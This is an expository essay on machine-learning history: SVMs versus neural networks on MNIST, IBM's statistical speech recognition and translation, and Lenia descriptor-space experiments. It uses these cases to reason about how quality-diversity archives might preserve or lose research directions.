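A straight boundary can no more compute XOR than the perceptron could. But the difficulty disappears if the machine has a third input, the product x₁x₂, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. (The hidden unit in the earlier XOR network computed this same product.) SVMs add such products wholesale by means of a kernel, a formula that compares two examples as if somebody had written out all the products beforehand. For instance, the kernel

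K(x, z) = (x · z + 1)⁹

covers every product of up to nine pixels. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has more than 10²⁰ of them, and the kernel takes them all into account with one dot product and one power. The trained machine classifies a new picture x by the sign of

Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where the αᵢ are numbers found in training. Most of them are usually zero. The examples whose αᵢ is not zero are the support vectors, and they lie at the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of it. An SVM therefore has one adjustable layer on top of an enormous fixed one, rather like Rosenblatt's Mark 1, and avoids the problem of training hidden units altogether.

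Vapnik's theory explained why a machine with so many product terms need not simply memorise its training data. In 1998 LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, summarised the theoretical and experimental work on this question with the approximate formula

E_test − E_train = k · (h/P)^α

Here E_train is the error rate on the P training examples, E_test is the error rate on new examples, h is the machine's capacity (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), k is a constant, and α is between 0.5 and 1. A wide margin keeps h low no matter how many product terms there are. A low h helps most when P is small, as it was for most problems in the 1990s.

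The success of neural networks had no comparable explanation. LeCun and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units and about 795,000 adjustable parameters on 60,000 examples, and called its reasonably low error on new examples "somewhat of a mystery". They also reported that local minima did not seem to be a major problem in practice, but had no theory to explain why. A careful researcher in 1998 could reasonably prefer the method whose success had an explanation.

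Test results also favoured SVMs as a general-purpose tool. LeCun and colleagues tested many methods on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, of which 10,000 serve as the test set. An SVM given the raw pixels got 1.4% of the test digits wrong, while ordinary networks with one hidden layer got at least 4.5% wrong. Only convolutional networks did better than that SVM on raw pixels, with error rates down to 0.95%. A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so it can detect a stroke wherever it appears. It resembles Fukushima's neocognitron but learns by backpropagation. Its designers had built in the knowledge that nearby pixels are related. The SVM used no such knowledge and would have done just as well if the pixels of every picture had been scrambled in the same way.

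SVMs also became easier to train. In *Using Analytic QP and Sparseness to Speed Training of Support Vector Machines*, Platt split the optimisation into the smallest possible pieces, each of which a formula can solve, so programmers no longer needed a specialised numerical library.

### How far out of favour

The best-known evidence of the change comes from a 2003 paper, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. In it, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour with researchers in the previous five years. They added that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), then as now a leading machine learning conference, had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance.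 The correlation was positive for SVMs and for two families of techniques based on probability, Bayesian networks and variational methods.

This is a second-hand report without figures, and a correlation does not prove that reviewers penalised papers for using the words. Networks were an established technique by 2000, so they may have attracted more routine submissions. Either way, authors had a reason to leave the words out of their titles. Simard and colleagues also blamed the slowdown on a belief that getting good results from networks took "arcane black magic". Platt, the third author, had made SVMs faster to train, so he knew the advantages of the rival method.

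Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, told Toronto Life that the students in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto were "outsiders" in the early 2000s. He said the lab had ten or so students at a time when jobs and funding in AI were scarce.

Neural networks did fall out of favour, but mostly among specialists in machine learning. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) seems to contradict this, because it found that publications on neural networks had clearly overtaken those on symbolic AI in citations by the mid-1990s. But its search terms for symbolic AI were phrases such as "expert system" and "Prolog", and its searches for both fields left out kernel methods. Symbolic AI was declining for its own reasons, so networks could gain on it while losing ground to SVMs. The count also covers all of science, where many people used networks as a tool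 without doing research on them.

### Where the work continued

Banks judged digit readers on speed as well as accuracy. According to the history column in Communications of the ACM, NCR built the Bell Laboratories digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Two years later LeCun and colleagues reported that the system was reading millions of cheques a month. An ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to recognise one digit, some 35 times as many as LeNet-5, the convolutional network at the core of the system. A simplified SVM needed only about 60% more operations than LeNet-5, but its error rate was slightly higher.

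Neural networks survived in commercial use, but this did little to develop them, because a bank whose network already read cheques had no reason to pay for a new kind. New methods came from a few research groups. Communications of the ACM names Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's at New York University, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano, Switzerland.

Three of these four groups shared a source of support. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) launched a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, a name that did not mention neural networks. Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others had proposed it, according to CIFAR (2024), and Hinton directed it until 2013, according to CIFAR's short biography *Geoffrey Hinton*. LeCun also belonged to the programme, and Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, describes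 it as the place where he, Hinton and Bengio came together.

CIFAR gives its own programme much of the credit for the revival, but it is not a neutral judge. Schmidhuber's group worked outside the programme and produced some of the strongest results of the period, so neural network research would probably have survived without it. The programme's most plausible contribution was contact between groups, which the various inventors of backpropagation had lacked in the 1970s. By the 2000s the main groups shared ideas and students.

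### What raised the scores

More data came first. Simard and colleagues had no new handwriting, so they manufactured it. For each training picture, the program drew a random shift for every pixel and smoothed these shifts so that neighbouring pixels moved together. It then redrew the digit, and the result looked as if a slightly unsteady hand had written it. Keysers, whose comparison of digit readers comes up again below, estimated that the network could see about 1,000 such variants of every original. Simard and colleagues also tried simpler "affine" distortions, which shift, rotate or slant the whole picture. The error rates were:

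| Network | Affine distortions | Elastic distortions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 800 units | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Without distortions, the network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.6%. LeCun and colleagues had reported 4.5% for a slightly larger network of the same design. Most of the gap between ordinary networks and SVMs in 1998 therefore came from how people trained the networks. Simard and colleagues suggested that the improvement came from computers that were about 30 times faster, which allowed hundreds of passes through the data instead of about 20, and from a different measure of error, which sped up learning.

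In 2006 the groups in the CIFAR programme began to publish ways of training deeper networks. The main idea was pretraining, in which each layer first learns to represent its input without any labels, and backpropagation then adjusts the whole network. The results table in *The MNIST Database*, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges updated until 2012, gives a rough idea of the benefit. Without distorted examples, a large convolutional network with random features misclassified 0.89% of the digits, and one that had learned its features from unlabelled pictures misclassified 0.62%.

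Pretraining drew researchers back to deep networks, but it later turned out to be unnecessary for recognising the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group trained a network with five hidden layers, none of them convolutional, and about 12 million weights. They used ordinary backpropagation and elastic distortions of the training images. The network ran on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed to draw video games by doing thousands of simple calculations at once, and reached an error rate of 0.35%. Two years later a committee of 35 convolutional networks from the same group reached 0.23%.

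By then networks had begun to win in fields with much more money at stake. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft applying networks to speech, and within months they matched a system the company had worked on for over a decade. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network running on GPUs, in the ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. AlexNet beat the next entry by about ten percentage points.

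Cardon and colleagues interviewed a computer vision researcher who recalled that the announcement shocked people who had spent ten years refining their own methods. Some objected on the spot that such a network could not work for object recognition. The researcher also recalled someone asking LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from those of the 1980s, and LeCun answering that they were exactly the same. That was an exaggeration, but a fair description of the basic design.

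### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even when it is no better than its rivals, and that a good idea can lose because it doesn't suit them. Deep networks are her main example. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but they needed huge numbers of parallel multiplications, and ordinary processors worked largely one step at a time. The chips that eventually solved the problem were originally developed for video games.

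Hooker thinks the lottery is becoming harder to escape. Chip makers now design processors specifically for today's networks, so an idea that requires a different kind of calculation is at a greater disadvantage than it would have been on a general-purpose machine. One of her examples is the capsule network, a design Hinton championed, whose operations ran poorly on existing chips.

The digit results partly support the argument. The 2010 network needed a GPU to be practical, and its learning rule dated from 1986. But the convolutional network of 2003, running on ordinary processors, had already matched or beaten the best published SVMs, and much of its advantage came from the elastic distortions. ImageNet also required somebody to collect and label over a million photographs. The argument is also hard to refute, because supporters of any failed idea can say that the right machine has not been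 built yet.

An archive that scored networks by a test run in 1998 would have measured how well they performed with that year's computers and data, which was the wrong measure for deciding what to develop over the next fifteen years. Some better evidence was already available. LeCun and colleagues had trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 examples, found that its error was still falling, and predicted that networks' advantages in speed and memory would grow as databases got larger. An archive that stored only the final error rate would have discarded that evidence.

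### A historical replay on handwritten digits

A historical replay applies a selection rule to what people knew at a past date and compares its choices with what happened later. MNIST is a good subject because researchers tested networks and SVMs on the same digits for years. This small replay uses three papers: the 1998 comparison by LeCun and colleagues, a 2002 paper on SVMs by Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf, and the 2003 paper by Simard and colleagues. The quality score is accuracy on the 10,000 test digits, so each wrong digit adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

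*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) describes in detail how DeCoste and Schölkopf improved the SVM. They trained an SVM on straightened digits, kept only its support vectors, added 12 copies of each, shifted by one or two pixels, and trained a second SVM on the enlarged set. The table shows each family's lowest error rate in these papers.

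| Year | Networks | SVMs | Holder of a single digit-recognition cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.7% | 0.8% | Three LeNet-4 networks combined |
| 2002 | 0.7% | 0.56% | SVM with shifted support vectors |
| 2003 | 0.4% | 0.56% | Convolutional network with elastic distortions |

If the archive has one cell per task, the network holds the cell for digit recognition in 1998, loses it to the SVM in 2002 and regains it in 2003. The archive ends up with the right answer, but the 2003 network came from outside it. Simard had worked on digit recognition at Bell Laboratories and co-written the earlier comparison with LeCun and Vapnik, and he was still developing networks at Microsoft after the SVM set its record.

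A search that depends on its own archive has no outsider to keep developing an abandoned method. Suppose every new candidate is a changed copy of a stored one, and no single change turns an SVM into a network. Once networks lose their only cell in the archive, no later round can produce one, because none of the parents is a network. They can return only if somebody outside the archive is still developing them or if the generator can propose one from scratch. A language model could propose one because its training text describes networks, but the new network would have to beat the SVM at the first attempt.

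The results of Simard and colleagues show how hard that would have been. Their network needed two ingredients to beat 0.56%. Elastic distortions without the convolutional design gave 0.7%, and the convolutional design with affine distortions gave 0.6%. An archive with one cell would have rejected both, and would have accepted only a candidate that had both ingredients at once. (The second case is close. The published figure has a single decimal, so the true error could have been as low as 0.55%.)

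If the archive has a separate cell for each combination of task and method family, networks don't compete with SVMs and nothing is lost. The 1998 network stays in its cell through 2002, even though it makes 14 more errors than the SVM. The convolutional network with affine distortions, at 0.6%, has to beat only the older network's 0.7%, so it enters the archive and can be the parent of the version that reaches 0.4%. The finer cells let networks improve in two ordinary steps instead of one difficult one. A minimum score would undo this, as it did in the example with invented scores. With an error limit of 0.65% in 2002, the 1998 network would have been removed.

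An archive with cells for several tasks might have kept the convolutional network even if it didn't label methods by family. *Learning methods for generic object recognition* compared SVMs and convolutional networks on photographs of toy animals, people and vehicles, and found error rates of about 13% for SVMs and 7% for the networks on plain backgrounds. A network that had been replaced in the cell for digit recognition could have stayed in the cell for toy recognition, and its descendants could have competed again for the digit cell. Mouret and Clune saw lineages take detours of this kind in their experiments.

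Some of these changes of holder may have been due to chance. The network's whole lead in 1998 was about 0.1 percentage points, or ten digits, which was also the uncertainty LeCun and colleagues gave for their error rates. For the 2003 result, Keysers drew many random samples from the test digits and counted how often each method came out ahead. The network beat the SVM of DeCoste and Schölkopf in 96% of them, so its lead was probably real. Keysers also listed an SVM from Hitachi with an error rate of 0.42%, the same as the more exact figure for the network. In a tie, MAP-Elites keeps whichever candidate arrived first, so publication dates could have decided whether the archive contained a network.

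MNIST also has no separate set of digits for tuning a method. Keysers warned that some researchers may have tried many settings on the test digits and reported the best result. Simard and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 10,000 of the training digits for tuning. But a rule that replaces the incumbent method after any improvement, however small, favours anyone who tunes on the test digits.

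The third version of the replay takes its cells from a learned descriptor. Nobody appears to have run it, so what follows is reasoning, not a result. In this version, a model in 2002 would have learned the descriptor by compressing the titles and abstracts of machine learning papers of the time into short codes. Papers on SVMs shared words such as "kernel" and "margin", and papers on networks shared "hidden units" and "backpropagation". A code with enough numbers would probably have kept the two groups apart, and the archive would have behaved like the one with cells for each family.

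The digit papers of 2002 and 2003 share a test set and a central idea, which is to train on altered copies of the examples. A model limited to a shorter code might have given both papers the same one, meaning roughly "digit recognition with altered examples", and the network and the SVM would then have competed for one cell. Keysers's analysis suggests that this grouping would have been defensible. The four leading systems in that study all took special measures to cope with variation in handwriting, and the choice between networks, SVMs and direct comparison with stored examples seemed to matter less.

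Retraining would have made the outcome even less certain. If the model learned only from accepted conference papers, and conferences accepted fewer papers on networks each year, later versions of the descriptor would have been less likely to represent differences between networks. Authors who dropped "neural networks" from their titles would have removed one of the clearest signs that a paper was about them. Whether the archive kept a network would have depended on the length of the code, the choice of papers and the year of training, none of which is related to the merits of networks.

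Keeping the less accurate systems would also have had an immediate benefit. Keysers found that the four systems made different mistakes, and that only eight test digits were misclassified by all four. A simple vote among the four, with the network breaking ties, would have got 0.35% wrong, compared with 0.42% for the network alone. A single network did not reach 0.35% until Cireșan and colleagues used a GPU in 2010.

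In this replay, the network misclassified at most 14 more digits out of 10,000 than the SVM. That gap is far too small to explain networks' poor standing among machine learning researchers, which had more to do with theory, convenience and networks' reputation for black magic. A model judge trained on the conference decisions of the time would have learned those preferences and would probably have scored networks lower than the test did.

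## Statistical speech recognition and translation, where the standard of quality was disputed

Supporters of neural networks and supporters of SVMs could agree on how well a system performed by counting the digits it misclassified. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation did not agree on how to measure quality. A group at IBM judged its systems by how many words they got right. Many linguists and AI researchers wanted systems to reveal something about language, and IBM's revealed very little.

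The idea behind the IBM systems dated from the 1940s. In a 1947 letter quoted in a Stanford lecture, the mathematician Warren Weaver imagined a Russian article as English "coded in some strange symbols". Two years later he proposed attacking translation with statistics and information theory, the mathematical study of communication. Researchers soon dropped the proposal, giving theoretical reasons. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), however, Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM thought the true obstacles were weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text.

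### Two verdicts from John Pierce

American agencies mostly paid for translation systems built from dictionaries and hand-written rules. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on this work. Its chairman was John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor.

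The case against machine translation in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) was largely economic. The country had more translators than work for them. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words. Machine translations that people then had to correct cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words and took 109 days on average to deliver. Uncorrected output was cheaper, but in a test with physics texts, its readers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

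ALPAC still wanted the government to support computational linguistics, but as a science, with experts judging proposals on their scientific worth rather than on any foreseeable use in translation. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. The government also lacked practical ways to measure translation quality, and the committee asked for them.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. He faults the committee for considering only the government's need to read Russian, and for comparing general-purpose systems with a 1954 demonstration that handled a small set of chosen sentences. But funding had begun to decline before the report. Four university projects had closed or lost their funding by 1964, and Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had been reducing their spending for four or five years. Hutchins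 also accepts that the translations were poor. The committee's short-term forecast was sound, but it was based on the record of rule-based systems, and nobody had yet tried Weaver's proposal on a large scale.

Pierce turned to speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010) quotes the letter at length. Pierce accused the field of attracting money through glamour and deceit. He said its researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and gained no "simple, clear, sure knowledge" from them. His scientific argument was that listeners guess much of what they hear. *Whither Speech Recognition* (Furui, 2015) repeats his example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to take dictation from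 anybody would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

Bell Laboratories stopped its own research for several years. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than ALPAC. Most other American groups either left the field or kept to narrow problems, such as recognising single words from a short list.

### The noisy channel

IBM began research on speech in 1972. According to *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), it did so because it feared that computers would become powerful enough to satisfy every customer, and speech recognition was expected to use a great deal of computing power. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took charge of the speech group that summer.

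The group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker chooses a string of words W, and the voice, the room and the microphone turn it into a signal A. The recogniser has to find the most probable W, given A. By Bayes' theorem,

P(W | A) = P(A | W) · P(W) / P(A)

All the candidate sentences are competing to explain the same signal, so P(A) is the same for each of them and drops out. The recogniser chooses

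Ŵ = the W that maximises P(A | W) · P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic model, gives the chance that these words would produce this signal. The second, the language model, gives the chance that anybody would say these words, and so does the guessing that Pierce thought would take a native speaker's intelligence.

A linguist in the group offered to write "a little grammar" for the language model but never did. The group counted triples of words instead. It estimated the chance of a word w₃ after w₁ and w₂ by taking all the places in a large body of text where w₁ and w₂ occur together, and working out how often w₃ comes next. Many perfectly good triples never occur in the text, however, and a probability of zero would stop the recogniser from ever producing them. The group therefore mixed three frequencies:

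P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ · f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ · f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ · f(w₃)

Here f is a frequency in the text, and the λs are positive weights that add up to 1. If a triple is missing, the pair or the single word still contributes.

Finding enough text was hard. Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, recall that the group wanted ordinary sentences with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They tried IBM manuals, Voice of America broadcasts and children's novels, but these all used too many different words, so they settled on 1.5 million words of laser patents. Later they obtained about 100 million words of testimony from the government's antitrust suit against IBM.

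### Translation by the same formula

In 1987 the group applied the formula to translation, with French text F in place of the signal and an English sentence E in place of the words. The system treats F as if its writer had thought of E and the channel had garbled it into French. It looks for the E that maximises P(F | E) · P(E).

This example uses invented numbers to compare possible English originals of the French phrase "le chien noir". "The" becomes "le" with probability 0.6, "dog" becomes "chien" with probability 0.8, and "black" becomes "noir" with probability 0.5. French keeps the English word order with probability 0.5 and swaps the last two words with probability 0.2. For "the black dog", the probability of the French given the English, P(F | E), is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.048. For "the black cat" it is tiny, because "cat" becomes "chien" with probability 0.0001.

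| English phrase | Language model, P(E) | Translation model, P(F given E) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the black dog | 0.00002 | 0.048 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| the dog black | 0.0000001 | 0.12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| the black cat | 0.00005 | 0.000006 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

"The dog black" would score highest under the translation model alone, and "the black cat" would score highest under the language model alone. The product of their probabilities is 80 times higher for "the black dog" than for the next-best candidate, although the system has no rule about adjectives.

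The real translation model also allowed one English word to produce several French words or none. The group estimated the model's probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages and yielded about three million pairs of sentences. Nobody had marked which word translated which, so the program began by treating every pairing as equally likely and improved its estimates in rounds. Suppose the only data are "the dog / le chien" and "the cat / le chat". After one round, "the" produces "le" with probability 0.5 and "chien" or "chat" with 0.25 each, because "le" occurs in both pairs. In the second round, the program uses these figures to weight the possible pairings, which makes "chien" more likely to come from "dog" than from "the". The probability that "the" produces "le" rises to 0.6, and it approaches 1 with further rounds.

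Brown and colleagues tested an early version on 73 French sentences, using a vocabulary of 1,000 English words. They judged 48% of the translations reasonable, though only 5% matched the official version exactly. Correcting the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch.

### Prediction and explanation

The group sent its first results to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics. In a review dated 1 March 1988, which Jelinek later published, an anonymous referee wrote that researchers had universally recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950. The referee added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was beyond the scope of the conference. Jelinek called this a rejection, but Brown and Mercer say that COLING accepted the paper, and *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*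 (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) did appear in its proceedings.

The referee's opinion was common. Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammars, heard Jelinek speak in 1984. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, he recalls being sure that the approach could not possibly be useful. This confidence came partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1969 called the "probability of a sentence" an entirely useless notion. Ney (2012) writes in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* that most experts in AI and language processing agreed.

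Chomsky had argued in 1957 that any statistical model would have to rule out both "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order on the same grounds, since presumably neither had ever occurred in English. Yet English speakers recognise the first as grammatical and the second as not. The argument holds for simple word counts, and for the mixture formula above if none of the neighbouring pairs has ever occurred, because the formula then falls back on the frequencies of single words, which are the same in any order. But a model that groups words into classes can learn that adjectives usually come before nouns, and it will then prefer the first sentence. Liberman credits a 2000 paper by Fernando Pereira with showing that Chomsky's claim is not true of all statistical models.

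A second objection, which does not depend on that example, is that a model can predict which words will occur without explaining why speakers accept some sentences and reject others. The IBM translation model learned that the English word "hear" produces "bravo" with probability 0.992 and "entendre", the ordinary French verb for hearing, with probability 0.005, because English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!". These probabilities were excellent predictions for that parliament, but they did not explain what "hear" means.

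This criticism is convincing against word counts as a theory of language, but much weaker against a translation system, whose users want a readable translation. Jelinek defended the engineering view in an interview that IBM's *Speech recognition* quotes, saying that machines move on wheels instead of walking and fly without flapping their wings. The group was not opposed to linguistics, but Brown and Mercer say that they didn't know any. They later took a two-week course in French, added the forms of 12,000 French verbs and some simple syntax rules, and found that the translations improved.

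### How error rates became the standard

Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, and had to convince sceptics who remembered Pierce's letter. Under what became known as the common task method, every group received the same training material and the same test, and a program calculated the scores. The usual score for speech is

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

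where S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it missed, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker actually said.

Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But Liberman argues that the method answered Pierce's charge of deceit, because a system that did not work could no longer impress anybody. Newcomers could join without first collecting their own data, and DARPA could point to steady small gains when it asked for more money. Wayne also funded the IBM translation project when IBM's head of computer science regarded it as a luxury. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 to distribute shared data. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues write in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022) that a lack of such data had been holding back research.

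No experiment had shown that error rate was the right measure. DARPA chose it because it suited the programme's purpose and was hard to fake, but it also had drawbacks. At the workshop where Brown and Mercer spoke, the linguist Philip Resnik described how depressing it was to spend a year on an interesting idea and then gain more by doubling the training data. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson argued in the 1990s that small reductions in error would never lead to human performance, and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking and more basic research.

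The revolution came from deep networks, which contained even less linguistics than the IBM systems. They took over the acoustic model first. In the 2010s translation systems also changed to networks that produce the English directly from the French, estimating P(E | F) without splitting it into two factors. The noisy-channel formula largely went out of use, but researchers still trained systems on large bodies of text and compared them on shared tests. Today's large language models are successors to the earlier language model, and learn by predicting the next piece of text from far more than the previous two words. The IBM group had needed the field to change how it scored systems, but networks won under the existing score by making fewer errors.

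### A separate cell under the old score

What would a quality-diversity archive have done with statistical translation in 1988, if its quality score had been insight into language? The following analysis is the author's own, with invented numbers. Separating the direction from its rivals would have been easy, since the COLING referee recognised the approach at once. Suppose, then, that statistical systems have a cell of their own and that the archive sets no minimum score. Three systems arrive in this order:

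| System | Insight score | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.10 | 40% |
| Word counts from ten times as much text | 0.10 | 30% |
| Word counts restricted by a hand-written grammar | 0.30 | 50% |

The first system enters the empty cell. The second makes a quarter fewer errors but offers no more insight, so MAP-Elites discards it. The third replaces the first, although it is the least accurate of the three. The cell still contains a statistical system, but every further round selects for better grammar and ignores accuracy. If the archive had scored accuracy instead, it would have kept the second system and rejected the third.

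In the digit replay, separate cells were enough to save networks because both families were improving on the same test. Here, a separate cell would have kept the direction in name, but selection within the cell would have removed the trait that later made it successful. The basic limit described earlier also applies, because neither the descriptor nor the score includes the error rate.

Judging work on accuracy as well as insight would have solved the problem in 1988. It would not have helped Weaver's proposal much in 1949 or 1966, because nobody then had the text or the computers to build a system and count its errors.

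## Cellular automaton experiments: variety in one descriptor space and sameness in another

A cellular automaton is a grid of squares that all follow the same simple rule and often form elaborate patterns. Researchers can repeat a search for these patterns with different descriptors and compare the results, whereas they can't rerun the history of speech recognition with a different descriptor to find out which directions would have lasted. In the main experiment described here, they ran the same search program with five different descriptors and then measured each collection of patterns in all five descriptor spaces. Each collection was varied in the space that had guided its search and much less varied in the others.

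### Lenia

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, by the mathematician John Conway. Each square on its grid is alive or dead. At every step, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live square with two or three live neighbours survives, and all other squares die or stay dead. Some small patterns of live squares move across the grid, and large arrangements can work as a computer.

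Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, made this system continuous. A square in Lenia can have any value from 0 to 1, and its neighbourhood is a disc that may be many squares wide. At each step, the program takes a weighted average u of the values in the disc and updates the square's value A:

A ← A + Δt · G(u), kept between 0 and 1

G(u) = 2 · exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

Here Δt is a small time step, and μ and σ are settings of the rule. Growth is fastest when u equals μ and turns negative when u is far enough from μ. For example, with μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.03, a square grows only if u is between about 0.265 and 0.335. As in the Game of Life, squares die back when their surroundings are too empty or too crowded.

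Chan identified more than 400 "species" of self-sustaining pattern, which look rather like microscopic organisms, and sorted them into 18 families. People found many of the species by choosing promising patterns by eye and altering them.

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically-Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, gave this exploration to a program. It had 5,000 runs of Lenia, and for each run it had to choose the starting pattern and the settings of the rule. It chose at random for the first 1,000 runs and then repeated four steps:

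1. It picks a random point in descriptor space as a goal, inside a box that encloses all the descriptors reached so far.
2. It finds the earlier run whose descriptor is closest to the goal.
3. It makes random changes to the settings of that run and runs Lenia again.
4. It computes the descriptor of the new pattern and stores the result.

Much of the box is empty, so many goals lie beyond the patterns already found. The search therefore tends to spread outwards, which the researchers describe as equivalent to novelty search. The program has no quality score and never discards a pattern, so the descriptor affects the search only through the choice of parents.

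### Five measures of the same patterns

The researchers built five descriptor spaces, each with eight dimensions. They designed three by hand and trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on a large database of Lenia patterns to learn the other two. A VAE adds noise to its codes during training so that similar codes represent similar pictures.

| Descriptor space | Origin | What the eight numbers describe |
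|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-Fourier | Hand-made | How coarse or fine the texture is |
| Elliptical-Fourier | Hand-made | The shape of closed outlines |
| Lenia-Statistics | Hand-made | Statistics of a pattern's activity, taken from Chan's paper |
| BetaVAE | Learned | The whole picture, compressed |
| Patch-BetaVAE | Learned | Cropped pieces of the picture, compressed, to capture fine detail that BetaVAE represents poorly |

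They ran ten searches with each descriptor. To measure variety, they divided each of a space's eight dimensions into 20 intervals, giving 20⁸ = 25.6 billion bins, and counted the bins that contained at least one pattern. Two patterns counted as the same only if they fell into the same interval on all eight dimensions. Each search produced 5,000 patterns, so it could fill at most 5,000 bins.

Every search reached high variety in its own space and low variety in the other four. Etcheverry and colleagues plotted these results on a scale where the highest count in each space is 1, and gave no table of the counts. In their clearest example, the search in Spectrum-Fourier space found only vertical stripes of many different widths, although they had designed that space to describe textures in general. The stripes counted as varied in that space because stripes of different widths have different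 frequencies.

This result was partly expected, because a search that picks its goals in one space should do best in that space. It is more surprising that so little of the variety carried over, since all five descriptors applied to the same kind of picture and the researchers had chosen each to capture differences that might matter. If the five had been rough versions of one underlying notion of variety, a search that did well in one should have done reasonably well in the rest. But this experiment doesn't show how often two sensible descriptors disagree in general. Etcheverry and colleagues did not draw these five at random, and they told the paper's reviewers that many other spaces were possible.

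A later experiment with sounds gives the actual figures for a comparison of this kind. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, used MAP-Elites to evolve four-second sounds on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The quality score was similarity to a reference sound. One descriptor was hand-made and consisted of two standard measures of a sound's spectrum, its slope and its rolloff. The others came from an autoencoder or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of features along which the data vary most. Some versions retrained these models during the search. Afterwards the researchers placed the sounds from each learned space in the grid of the hand-made one:

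| Descriptor used in the search | Cells filled in its own space | Cells filled in the hand-made space |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, fixed | 74.46% | 22.85% |
| PCA, retrained | 41.69% | 20.77% |
| Autoencoder, fixed | 56.19% | 16.46% |
| Autoencoder, retrained | 51.06% | 21.84% |
| Hand-made | 88.18% | 88.18% |

The archive stores one sound per cell, so the fixed PCA search ended with about 7,446 sounds that its own descriptor placed in separate cells. In the hand-made space, these sounds occupied about 2,285 cells, so switching the archive to that descriptor would have discarded more than two thirds of them. Jónsson and colleagues take a more favourable view, noting that the sounds reached most areas of the hand-made grid, though not densely.

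The search in the hand-made space filled the most cells, but its sounds varied the least when measured by the average distance between two stored sounds across a larger set of audio features. That distance was 0.148, compared with about 0.51 for both PCA searches. Many of the sounds were also noticeably noisy. The distance measure favours the learned descriptors because both are computed from the same kind of features.

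### HOLMES, a system that adds new descriptor spaces

A search needs a way to measure difference before it can look for varied examples, but researchers often need varied examples to work out which differences to measure. *Curiosity-driven search for novel nonequilibrium behaviors* (2024) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem in simulated physics. Etcheverry and her colleagues responded by having the program learn several descriptor spaces as it explores. They called the aim "meta-diversity", which means finding different kinds of variety as well as varied patterns within each kind. Their system, HOLMES, works as follows:

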